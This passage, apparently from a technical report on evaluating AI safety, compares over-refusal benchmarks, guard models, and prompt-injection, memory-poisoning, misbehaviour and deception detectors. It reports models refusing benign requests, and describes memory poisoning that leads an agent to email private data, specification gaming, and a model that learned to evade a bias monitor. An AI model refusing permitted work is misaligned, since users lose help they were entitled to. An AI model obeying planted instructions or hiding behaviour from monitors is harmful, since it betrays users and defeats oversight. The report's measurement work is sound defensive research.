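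Even the order of the models can change from one test set to another. Gemma 2 refuses fewer prompts than Llama 3 on the full OR-Bench set but more on the hard subset. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) compared existing suites with a new set of benign prompts they had generated. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Their set's correlation was 0.78 with OR-Bench but −0.25 with XSTest, which is close enough to zero to be due to chance. A model that does well on one over-refusal suite may therefore do badly on another.

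Easy benign prompts can hide a defence's drawbacks. Hazimeh and colleagues tested defences on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in many words of its answer in parallel rather than from left to right. One defence, Self-Reminder, adds a safety reminder to each request. Another, RPO, appends a string of text that its developers optimised to resist attacks.

| Defence | Average attack success | Ordinary tasks refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
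|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0% | 12.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.4% | 0.9% | 20.6% |
| RPO | 43.5% | 0.2% | 28.3% |

The ordinary tasks were science questions, maths problems and programming exercises. On these tasks, both defences had almost no downside. On XSTest, they raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points. Each set had only 180 prompts, so the 8-point rise represents 15 extra refusals, and its exact size is uncertain.

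The false-alarm rate that users would experience is an average weighted by how often they send each kind of request, so neither column gives it. The model with RPO would refuse about 0.5% of benign requests if one in 100 resembled XSTest's and the rest resembled the ordinary tasks, and about 3% if one in ten resembled XSTest's. Hard suites overstate the overall rate because few everyday requests are that close to the boundary between benign and harmful, but ordinary tasks understate it for people who often make such requests at work, such as nurses asking about overdoses.

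An overall refusal rate can also hide differences between the groups that prompts are about. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's benign statements overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused one prompt in which the user said they were proud to be Jewish.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model refuses. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) reworded 2,000 benign prompts to make about 10,000, and found models that accepted one wording and refused another. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because the filter for rewordings required only moderate similarity in meaning, and some rewordings deliberately used harsher keywords. Still, a false-alarm rate measured on one wording of each request may not hold for others.

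### Three surveys with different answers

If safer models reliably refused more benign requests, an evaluator could test one kind of request and infer the result for the other. Three surveys measured both error rates on many models. In this table, a positive correlation means that models safer on harmful prompts also refuse more benign ones.

| Survey | Models | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | Correlation |
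|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 | About 1,000 that leading models had refused | About 600 from the same process | 0.89 (rank) |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | 80,359 from OR-Bench | 655 from OR-Bench | 0.03 |
| Deniz and colleagues | Up to 24 | 684 based mainly on Wikipedia | 1,768 based on AI incidents and red-team prompts | 0.84 (rank) |

Al Hasan and Biswas report their figure as −0.03 because they correlate over-refusal with harmful answers, not with safe behaviour. They conclude that a model's refusal rate on benign prompts is essentially useless for predicting how it handles harmful ones, but Deniz and colleagues conclude that the two are strongly linked.

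Part of the disagreement comes from a single model. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's benign prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. No other model refused more than about 11% of the benign prompts, and an ordinary correlation gives such an outlier a lot of weight. Without Airavata, the published figures give a correlation of 0.40. The rank correlation, which the other two surveys report, is 0.31 with Airavata included. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero, but it would be too strong to conclude that there is no relationship. Airavata's refusal rate may partly reflect weak ability, since the judge was told to count evasive answers as refusals.

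Even a correlation of 0.84 isn't enough to infer one error rate from the other. Deniz and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model GPT-120B, Qwen3.5-27B and Claude 3.5 each responded safely to about 99% of harmful prompts but refused 13%, 16% and 32% of benign ones, respectively. Gemini 3 and Gemma 3 27B refused almost no benign prompts, but responded safely to only 55.5% and 85.5% of harmful ones. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 did well on both. GPT-5 responded safely to 96.9% of harmful prompts and refused 7.2% of benign ones, while Claude 4.5 responded safely to 93.2% and refused 3.2%.

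### A trade-off within a model and a correlation across models

A model can face a strict trade-off between the two errors even if the error rates are uncorrelated across models. Lowering the threshold at which a model refuses makes it refuse more harmful requests and more benign ones. But models also differ in how well they separate harmful requests from benign ones. In this invented example, the first three models differ only in their thresholds, while the last three differ mainly in how well they separate the two kinds of request.

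| Model | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 31% | 93% |
| Moderate | 16% | 84% |
| Permissive | 7% | 69% |
| Poor separation | 31% | 69% |
| Medium separation | 16% | 84% |
| Good separation | 7% | 93% |

More false alarms go with better detection among the first three models and with worse detection among the last three. Across all six, the correlation is about zero, although each model would still face a trade-off between the two errors if its developers moved its threshold. A benign-only test gives the permissive model and the model with good separation the same 7% false-alarm rate, but the permissive model misses 31% of harmful requests and the other misses 7%.

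The models surveyed by Al Hasan and Biswas differ in both caution and quality. Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B differ mostly in caution. Llama refused 11.1% of benign prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek refused 0.3% and gave harmful answers to 29.7%. Qwen 2.5 7B did much better than Airavata on both measures, with rates of 0.8% and 0.2%. The two error rates will be strongly correlated across models that differ mostly in caution, but probably only weakly correlated if the models also vary widely in quality.

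Steering experiments show the trade-off within one model more directly. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) added a fixed "refusal vector" to two models' internal activations to make them more likely to refuse without retraining. They then adjusted the vector to keep activations close to normal on benign prompts while preserving its effect on harmful ones.

| Model | Attack success | Benign prompts fully answered | Benign prompts at least partly answered |
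|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.5% | 56.3% | 95.3% |
| With refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% | 88.4% |
| With adjusted vector | 27.5% | 61.3% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 43.7% | 56.6% |
| With refusal vector | 15.3% | 39.0% | 51.9% |
| With adjusted vector | 20.3% | 41.0% | 54.1% |

On Qwen, the plain refusal vector reduced both attack success and full answers to benign prompts by 18 points. If partial answers count as false alarms, the harm gap barely changed, from 23.8 to 24.3 points, and the vector mostly moved the refusal threshold. If partial answers are acceptable, the gap grew from 63 to 74 points.

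For Qwen, the adjusted vector lowered attack success and raised the rate of full answers compared with the original model. Each change was about 5 points on roughly 320 prompts, so chance may have played a part. For Llama, the adjusted vector was only a compromise between the original model and the plain refusal vector. The benign prompts came from FalseReject and the harmful ones from HarmBench, so the gap between the two rates partly reflects differences between the collections. The changes in each rate are more informative because every version of a model received the same prompts.

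Extra caution increases refusals of benign prompts much more in some models than in others. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling models to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on hard benign ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 points on harmful prompts but only 10 on the benign ones. An evaluator who saw only the rise in benign refusals would not know how much harmful refusals had risen.

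### Training can improve both

Better training can reduce one error without increasing the other. In the FalseReject study, Zhang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 of their own. They counted refusals and safe partial answers as good responses to harmful prompts, and full answers and safe partial answers as good responses to benign prompts.

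| General training data | FalseReject examples | Good responses, AdvBench (harmful) | Good responses, SORRY-Bench (harmful) | Good responses, OR-Bench-Hard-1K (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | No | 100% | 91.8% | 53.3% |
| Tülu 3 | Yes | 100% | 94.7% | 77.5% |
| OpenThoughts | No | 32.3% | 44.4% | 97.8% |
| OpenThoughts | Yes | 100% | 96.7% | 99.9% |

Adding the FalseReject examples to the Tülu 3 data, which includes some safety training, mainly reduced false alarms. Adding them to OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning problems, mainly made the model safer. Neither addition increased the other type of error.

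The scoring makes this look somewhat easier than it is. The FalseReject examples teach a model to explain the harmless reading of a request and warn about the harmful one. The scoring counts such safe partial answers as good for both harmful and benign prompts, so a model could score perfectly by answering every request this way. Someone with an ordinary question might find the warning annoying, but the scoring would not count it as a false alarm.

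A separate detector can also help. Hazimeh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on LLaDA-8B's internal activations for each prompt. It cut average attack success from 63.3% to 11.3% and left refusals on XSTest at 12.2%. Here too the harmful and benign sets don't match, because most of the harmful prompts were disguised with jailbreaks and the benign ones weren't. The experiments on encoded requests showed that a low false-alarm rate on plain requests may not hold for disguised ones.

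### How prompts and judges affect the correlation

Most of XSTest's prompts are matched one to one, but none of the three correlations comes from prompts matched this way. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both errors on XSTest, but the correlation they report is for OR-Bench. Its harmful and benign prompts are matched only loosely, in that they come from the same rewriting process. Most of the benign prompts are also fairly easy, and many models had near-perfect scores on the harmful ones too. Five gave no harmful answers, and their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 0.2% to 10.4%. When a test is too easy to reveal differences in safety, the correlation can't reflect them.

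Cui and colleagues used nearly the same harmful prompts but only the hardest benign ones. Choosing benign prompts that leading models had refused widens the differences between cautious and permissive models, but it probably doesn't create the whole correlation, since models within each family mostly kept the same order on the full set. Their survey also measures refusals on both harmful and benign prompts, so a general tendency to decline raises both rates. The other two surveys count a safe answer to a harmful prompt as a success, so a model can score as safe without refusing.

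Deniz and colleagues took their harmful and benign prompts from different sources and favoured prompts on which a separate panel of models disagreed. This selection helps to tell models apart, but it may also favour prompts that measure general caution, since cautious and permissive models disagree most on those. That would strengthen the correlation. People checked 200 prompts of each kind and agreed with nearly all the labels, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the correlation.

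Unreliable judging could explain a large part of the difference between the surveys, though probably not all of it. Al Hasan and Biswas scored all the responses with two judges. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their rates of harmful answers correlated at only 0.36. If the judges' errors were random and independent, a true correlation of 0.84 between over-refusal and harmful answers would appear as about 0.50. In the study by Deniz and colleagues, by contrast, the two judges of harmful answers ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97.

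Combining different tests into one score can also hide a relationship. Deniz and colleagues examined a safety leaderboard that averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two that scan responses for harmful language. Rankings based on the seven refusal tests agreed fairly well with rankings on their new harmful prompts (Kendall's rank correlation of 0.67), but rankings based on all nine tests did not (−0.02).

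### What a benign-only pass supports

A model that answers all 250 safe prompts in XSTest probably refuses less than about 1.2% of similar prompts, by the 3/n rule. It can answer questions that contain alarming words, at least when they are short, in English and not part of a longer conversation. Röttger and colleagues caution that doing well on a type of prompt doesn't necessarily show a general strength, although failing on it does show a specific weakness.

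A pass on hard prompts is usually, but not always, a sign that a model will answer everyday requests too. When Hazimeh and colleagues added Self-Reminder to another diffusion model, Dream-7B, refusals on XSTest stayed at about 28%, while refusals of maths problems rose from 2.2% to 6.7%. A developer who checked only for a change on XSTest would have missed the increase.

Passing a benign-only test is not evidence that a model is safe, and whether it should count against the model depends on the models being compared. Among the models Deniz and colleagues tested, a very low refusal rate was a warning sign, because permissive models tended to give more harmful answers. It was a much weaker warning sign among the open models Al Hasan and Biswas tested, because Qwen 2.5 models refused almost no benign requests and gave almost no harmful answers.

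Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model only on OpenThoughts. It gave good responses to 97.8% of the hard benign prompts in OR-Bench and safe responses to 32.3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. After they added the FalseReject examples to the training data, the OR-Bench rate rose by about 2 percentage points and the AdvBench rate by about 68. A developer who tested only the benign prompts would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

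## Tests of monitors and detectors

A *guard model* is a classifier, usually a small language model, that labels requests or responses safe or unsafe. Because it only labels text, both of its possible errors, missing unsafe text and flagging safe text, should be easy to measure, but evaluators often concentrate on misses. For example, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen guards on several collections of text. Two of them, both for prompt injection, contain only attacks, so they can be used to measure a guard's detection rate but not its false-alarm rate.

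### Ranking guards by detection rate

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open-source guard models on 79,331 texts. They ranked the models by detection rate because they consider missing harmful content riskier than flagging safe content.

All of the test's benign texts, which make up 45% of the total, come from one collection, RealToxicityPrompts. The other three collections, including HarmBench, supplied only harmful texts, so any guard that flags at least one of those texts has a precision of 100% on them. The study's appendix lists 100% for all 14 guards.

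The study doesn't report false-alarm rates, but they follow from the detection rates and precision. (Its charts show different counts for most of the guards, but its other published metrics agree with the figures below.)

| Guard | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harm gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard 4B | 84% | 46% | 38 | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77% | 31% | 46 | 0.76 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 25% | 44 | 0.73 |
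| PoliteGuard | 59% | 54% | 5 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% | 34 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% | 18 | 0.38 |
| Firing on everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.71 |

Qwen Guard ranks first by detection rate but seventh by harm gap. A guard that flagged every text would top the detection-rate ranking. PoliteGuard, which was built to classify politeness, is two places above ShieldGemma in that ranking, although it barely distinguishes harmful texts from benign ones.

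Harsh and colleagues have better support for their claim that a detection rate of 25% is too low whatever the precision, because the harm gap can't be larger than the detection rate.

Qwen Guard's first place also depends on how the evaluators counted its third label, "controversial". They counted it as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the detection rate would have been 47% instead of 84%, and Qwen Guard would have come tenth. The false-alarm rate would also have fallen, from 46% to about 7%, so the harm gap would have been 40 points instead of 38. The choice mostly moves the guard's threshold, but in a ranking by detection rate it looks like a large difference in quality.

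A further problem is that another classifier decided which texts were benign. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text from RealToxicityPrompts harmful if an automatic toxicity score exceeded 0.5. They also tried other cut-offs. Qwen Guard's false-alarm rate works out at about 25% with a cut-off of 0.3 and about 58% with 0.7, although the guard flagged the same 53,000 or so texts each time. The rate rose because the higher cut-off relabelled borderline texts as benign, so the guard's alarms on them counted as false.

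### Scoring both errors on the same items

Hu, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), drew about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. These are the average results for five general-purpose models acting as moderators, plus a variant of Llama trained to reason before answering:

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
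| Gemma 2 9B | 92.5% | 27.2% | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 84.8% | 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 40.3% | 49.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 79.2% | 16.5% | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.9% | 15.1% | 58.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.9% | 9.8% | 36.1 |

Gemma and Llama are tied on the harmful items alone. OLMo looks best if only the benign items are counted, but it misses more than half of the harmful ones. The reasoning variant of Llama is the most misleading case. Its detection rate is 13 points lower than the original's, which would look like a loss of safety in a harmful-only test, but its harm gap is 55 points larger.

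In *Safety-Flag*, dedicated guards made fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but some had more misses. The general-purpose models averaged a false alarm rate of 33% and a miss rate of 18%. Those rates were 5% and 35% for Llama Guard 3, 4% and 50% for ShieldGemma 9B, and 13% and 11% for WildGuard. WildGuard's result may overstate its accuracy, because one of the benchmarks comes from the same project.

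ShieldGemma does not look permissive in every test. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, and found that ShieldGemma models caught most unsafe content but often flagged safe content too. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), ShieldGemma blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries and only 1.3% of benign ones. The studies used different sizes of the model and different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Still, whether a guard is too strict or too lenient seems to depend on the test as well as the guard.

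In the medical study, a test with only harmful queries couldn't have separated Llama Guard from ShieldGemma, because both blocked over 98% of them. But Llama Guard also blocked 64 ordinary clinical questions, or 6.4% of the benign queries, which was about five times ShieldGemma's rate.

A ranking based on safety alone can reverse when a test also measures other qualities. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests guards that handle several kinds of media, and warns that a guard can score high on safety by flagging indiscriminately. OmniGuard-7B did best overall among the guards trained for the task, although Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 20 points higher on safety.

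### How F1 can reward firing on everything

A test with both kinds of case can still give a high score to a detector that fires on all of them. Many studies of guards report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. If a detector fires on every case, its detection rate is 1 and its precision is p, the share of harmful cases in the test. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p/(1 + p).

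If a share p of the cases is harmful, a detector that flags every case has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). This is 0.18 if 10% of the cases are harmful, 0.67 if half are, and 0.95 if 90% are. A detector that flags a share r of the cases at random has an expected F1 of about 2pr/(p + r), which is highest when r is 1. So 2p/(1 + p) is the best expected score for a detector that ignores what it reads. A detector that scores lower may still distinguish harmful cases from benign ones better than chance.

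*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the score for always answering "unsafe" on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether each of 571 records of AI agents at work is unsafe. The benchmark labels 52.7% of the records unsafe, so this strategy gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

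Models that behave very differently can have similar F1 scores, as two of the other models show. OpenAI's o3-mini flagged 3% of the benign records and about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.70. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 96% of the benign records and nearly all of the unsafe ones, and its F1 also works out at about 0.70. Their harm gaps were about 52 and 4 points, respectively.

Wang and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign cases that the detector lets through. Any detector that ignores the content scores 50%, whatever the mix of cases. The harm gap is twice the balanced accuracy minus 100 points, so the two measures rank detectors in the same order. Hu's ranking averages the F1 for harmful items with the F1 for benign ones. This also gives a low score to a model that flags nearly everything, and Llama 3.1 8B came last.

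Flagging every case would also give an F1 of 0.71 in the 14-guard comparison, higher than eight of the guards scored. *PreAct-Bench* has equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, so the same baseline there is 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored exactly 0.667 in all five of the benchmark's subject areas, almost certainly by flagging everything. It beat GPT-4o (0.613) and three dedicated guards (0.175 to 0.261).

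Two detectors with good, nearly equal F1 scores can still differ greatly in false alarms on other text. *Exstill* (2026), written by the developer of one of the guards it compares, reports that this guard scored within a point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on F1 for harmful content but flagged less than half as many harmless prompts. The six guards in that comparison had false-alarm rates ranging from 7% to 91% on the hard benign prompts from OR-Bench.

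### Benign cases from the wrong population

A detector's false-alarm rate is useful only if the benign test cases resemble those it will be used on. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) describes a detector that seemed excellent until Leong tested it on ordinary use. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants an instruction in an AI agent's stored memory. The agent later retrieves it and, for example, emails private data to the attacker. The detector checks the log of the agent's actions, mainly for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message.

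Given one session with a successful attack and one with a failed attack, the detector scored the successful attack higher 99% of the time. But an attacker had poisoned the memory in every session, including those used as negative cases, so none of them showed how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it.

Agents without poisoned memories also look things up before sending messages, for instance to find a colleague's address, and the detector fired on every benign session in which this happened. In tests with 13 models, its false-alarm rate was between 25% and 58%. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be correct. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

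Leong also tried checking who would receive the message. That check flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to people outside the company, and the check and the original detector combined still flagged 45% of them. This kind of attack requires the sequence of actions, so looking for that sequence gives a high detection rate, but the agent's normal work also includes it.

The way researchers produce benign cases can also make them unrealistic. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence, CASCADE, which screens text for prompt injections in systems that connect models to outside tools. About two-thirds of the 5,000 texts in its test set were made by placing another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as a line saying that the user had asked a tool for a summary.

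CASCADE fired on 19.9% of the original benign texts and 3.2% of the wrapped ones. Since nearly all the wrapped texts had an unwrapped twin, the two researchers could compare the same text in both forms:

| The same texts | Alone | In a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, fired on | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Malicious, fired on | 86.0% | 98.0% |

Wrapping the texts improved both error rates without changing the texts themselves. One reason is that benign texts always got the same neutral wrapper, while the four wrappers for malicious texts contained suspicious phrases. A rule based only on the wrapper would detect 73% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, compared with 61% detection and 6% false alarms for a separate rule engine with 93 patterns.

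The overall false-alarm rate of 11.7% therefore mostly reflects the makeup of the test set. About half of the benign texts had wrappers. If 90% of them did, the same defence's rate would be about 5%. On texts without wrappers or duplicates, the rate was 21%.

The overall rate also depends on what counts as a flag, because CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. If both referrals and blocks count, the detection rate is 94.8% and the false-alarm rate is 11.7%. If only blocks count, they are 0.8% and 1.5%. An evaluator who combined the 94.8% detection rate with the 1.5% false-alarm rate would overstate CASCADE's performance, because no single definition gives both rates. In this configuration CASCADE referred 68% of all texts to a person, and the benign texts it blocked included a question about resetting a forgotten password.

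Ordinary text can also be the wrong benign sample. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on more than 7,000 passages from emails, web pages and software documentation, and on tool outputs that an AI agent would receive, such as calendar entries and payment confirmations. Liu collected the benign tool outputs by running the correct tool calls for tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attack present. The false-alarm rates below use each detector's default threshold.

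| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | τ-bench outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Someone who tested the detectors only on ordinary text would choose ProtectAI v2 over Qualifire Sentinel, which is the wrong choice for either agent. A single false alarm can also stop a whole task. AgentDojo tasks involve three or four tool outputs on average, so ProtectAI v2's 30% false-alarm rate would block 69% of the tasks.

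### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Detectors with different thresholds are hard to compare, because one may detect more attacks just because it fires more often. If each detector gives a score, an evaluator can set each threshold so that the detector fires on, for example, 1% of benign cases, and then compare the detection rates. Unlike F1, these rates don't depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set, and a detector that scores cases at random will detect about 1% of attacks.

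Liu did this for the two agent benchmarks and for BIPIA, an older benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code. These are detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
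| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. ProtectAI v2 did no better than chance on two of the three benchmarks. The fifteen detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01.

PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Liu tested it on attacks that weren't in the training data, but the surrounding emails and tables were of the same kind. The form of the input seems to matter more than the attack. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52% of the outputs containing those attacks and 56% of the outputs containing the other nine.

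False-alarm rates were more strongly correlated between the two agent benchmarks than detection rates were (rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.28), and the correlation for detection could be due to chance. Results from a benign-only test on one agent's tools may therefore carry over to another agent better than results from a harmful-only test. Liu regards the detection rates as upper limits, because real attackers adapt.

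Liu set each threshold on the same benign outputs used for scoring. This favours the detectors, because a company has to choose its threshold in advance. For AgentDojo, the 1% limit allows only five false alarms among 585 outputs, so a few unusual outputs could shift the threshold noticeably. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which compares guards at a 5% limit, repeats its comparison by choosing thresholds on one part of the data and scoring the guards on another, with no conversation split between the two. It also found that reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves an evaluator few thresholds to choose from.

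If one tool output in 1,000 contained an attack, only about 8% of alarms from Horizon-Labs, the best detector on AgentDojo, would be correct, even at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Monitors for misbehaviour

Some monitors look for misbehaviour by an AI system instead of harmful text from users. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of this kind on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair are to the same task, but only one contains misbehaviour, so a monitor can't do well just by recognising which tasks are risky. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, wrong answers that follow a hint from the user, and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose).

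Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates. Across 22 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.54 (95% confidence interval about −0.78 to −0.15), so the relationship is probably real but loose. Correlations from fewer models are less reliable. When Wang and colleagues compared how well models recognised benign records with how well they avoided harmful tasks, the correlation was −0.64 among seven models and 0.02 among 18.

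Asking the monitor to quote evidence for its verdict reduced misses on explicit safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. It helped little with answers that followed a user's hint, perhaps because no single passage in such an answer shows the problem.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a better monitor. After training on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero with only 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on hinted answers instead, it missed little misbehaviour in almost every category. But it also flagged between 64% and 93% of benign responses, so a test with only misbehaving responses would have made it look much better than it was.

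These results come from unusually clear cases. For specification gaming, the researchers kept a response only if two experts agreed that it was gaming and a clearly benign response to the same task existed. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes ambiguous cases, on which monitors would probably produce more false positives and false negatives.

*PreAct-Bench* sets a harder task. The monitor reads the first steps of a plan, each of which looks innocent on its own, and must predict whether the plan will end in something unethical. To pass, a monitor must miss at most 25% of the unethical plans and have a precision of at least 70% at an assumed base rate of 8%. None of the seven monitors in this part of the study met both criteria. The table shows five of them, with the false-alarm rates implied by their precision.

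| Monitor | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 26.8% | 89.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.8% | 44.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.1% | 89.6% | 0.4% |

Gemma was the only model to meet the limit on misses, and a harmful-only test would have ranked it first. Qwen3 30B exceeded that limit by less than two points, which could easily be due to chance.

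Whether these monitors would be useful depends heavily on the 8% base rate. That figure comes from estimates of how many user queries are malicious, and the benchmark's designers acknowledge that it isn't the rate at which models misbehave. Calculator hacking, the behaviour that OpenAI measured in GPT-5.4's traffic, was about 230 times rarer. At that lower rate, Qwen3 30B's precision would be about 3%. GPT-5.4's perfect precision is also uncertain, because the benchmark has only about 500 ethical plans. By the 3/n rule, GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%. If one plan in 1,000 were unethical, its precision could then be as low as 10%.

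### Deception detectors and the missing harmful cases

For some kinds of misbehaviour, evaluators lack harmful cases. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider detectors for strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Such a detector might read the model's internal activations or ask it follow-up questions. The researchers argue that nobody yet has enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

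False alarms should still be easier to measure than missed deception. A request for a recipe gives a model little reason to deceive anyone, so if a detector flags 1% of the answers to such requests, nearly all of those alarms are probably false. But that false-alarm rate would apply only to easy cases. The most informative benign cases would resemble deception, as fiction and honest mistakes do, and these are hard to label for the reasons Smith and colleagues give. Measuring the detection rate would also require confirmed cases of deception.

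The first difficulty is deciding whether deceptive behaviour is strategic. Stick insects deceive predators with their bodies, and opossums play dead by instinct, but a poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. To test this, one could see whether the dog changes tactics when its owner is clearly sceptical.

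Smith and colleagues discuss an AI model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The researchers rewarded it for favouring some nationalities and used a monitor to penalise it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. This could be a plan to hide the bias or just a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues suspect a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but say that further experiments are needed to find out. One such experiment would change what the model believes about its situation and check whether its behaviour changes.

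The second difficulty is role-play. Models rarely deceive by default, so researchers often put them in a fictional scenario that encourages it. The model may then be trying to mislead someone, or it may be playing a deceptive character because the prompt seems to ask for one. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether behavior in these scenarios counts as strategic deception.

The third is that a prompt can change what a model believes. A model that gives one answer in a neutral setting and the opposite answer after reading some background material may have accepted the material as true. If so, its second answer is honest, even though it looks like a lie.

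Wrong labels can make a good detector and a bad one look the same. Suppose a share w of the transcripts labelled deceptive contain real strategic deception, and the rest are role-play. If a detector fires on a share d of the real cases and a share r of the role-play, its measured detection rate is

wd + (1 − w)r.

As an invented example, suppose that w, the share of test transcripts that contain real deception, is 60%, and the rest are role-play. A detector that catches 90% of real deception and ignores role-play would score 54%, while one that catches 20% and flags all role-play would score 52%. More transcripts from the same source wouldn't help distinguish the two detectors.

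Smith and colleagues weigh five ways around the problem. They consider them valuable but expect most of them to run into similar difficulties:

- **Detecting falsehood instead of deception.** Researchers would look for statements that the model itself believes to be false, which avoids judging its intentions. They would still need to know what it believes, though, and a model can mislead people without saying anything false, as the loan summaries may have done.

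- **Taking labels from written reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and some state an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues think such labels are sound for current models but may not remain so. The labels would also cover only deception that a model writes down, and a detector might do worse on the rest.

- **Training models to deceive.** This gives researchers control over when the behaviour occurs. But a model trained to misbehave whenever it sees a trigger phrase may only be carrying out a reflex, so its motives and beliefs are no easier to establish.

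- **Collecting cases from real use.** These avoid the artificial scenarios that invite role-play, but someone still has to decide which cases are deceptive. Like calculator hacking, they may also be very rare.

- **Hoping that detectors generalise.** A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues note that this kind of generalisation has often succeeded in machine learning, but confirming it would require the examples that are missing. The results for PIGuard and for the monitor trained on insecure code are not encouraging.

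## Evidence from deployed systems

A test made of selected prompts helps forecast safety only if models that do better on it also misbehave less in ordinary use. Checking this requires test scores and real misbehaviour rates for several models, and usually only the developer has both. Williams and colleagues published such a check for OpenAI's models in July 2026. They compared Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of selected failures, with a method they call deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real conversations that an older model handled.

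### Replaying real conversations

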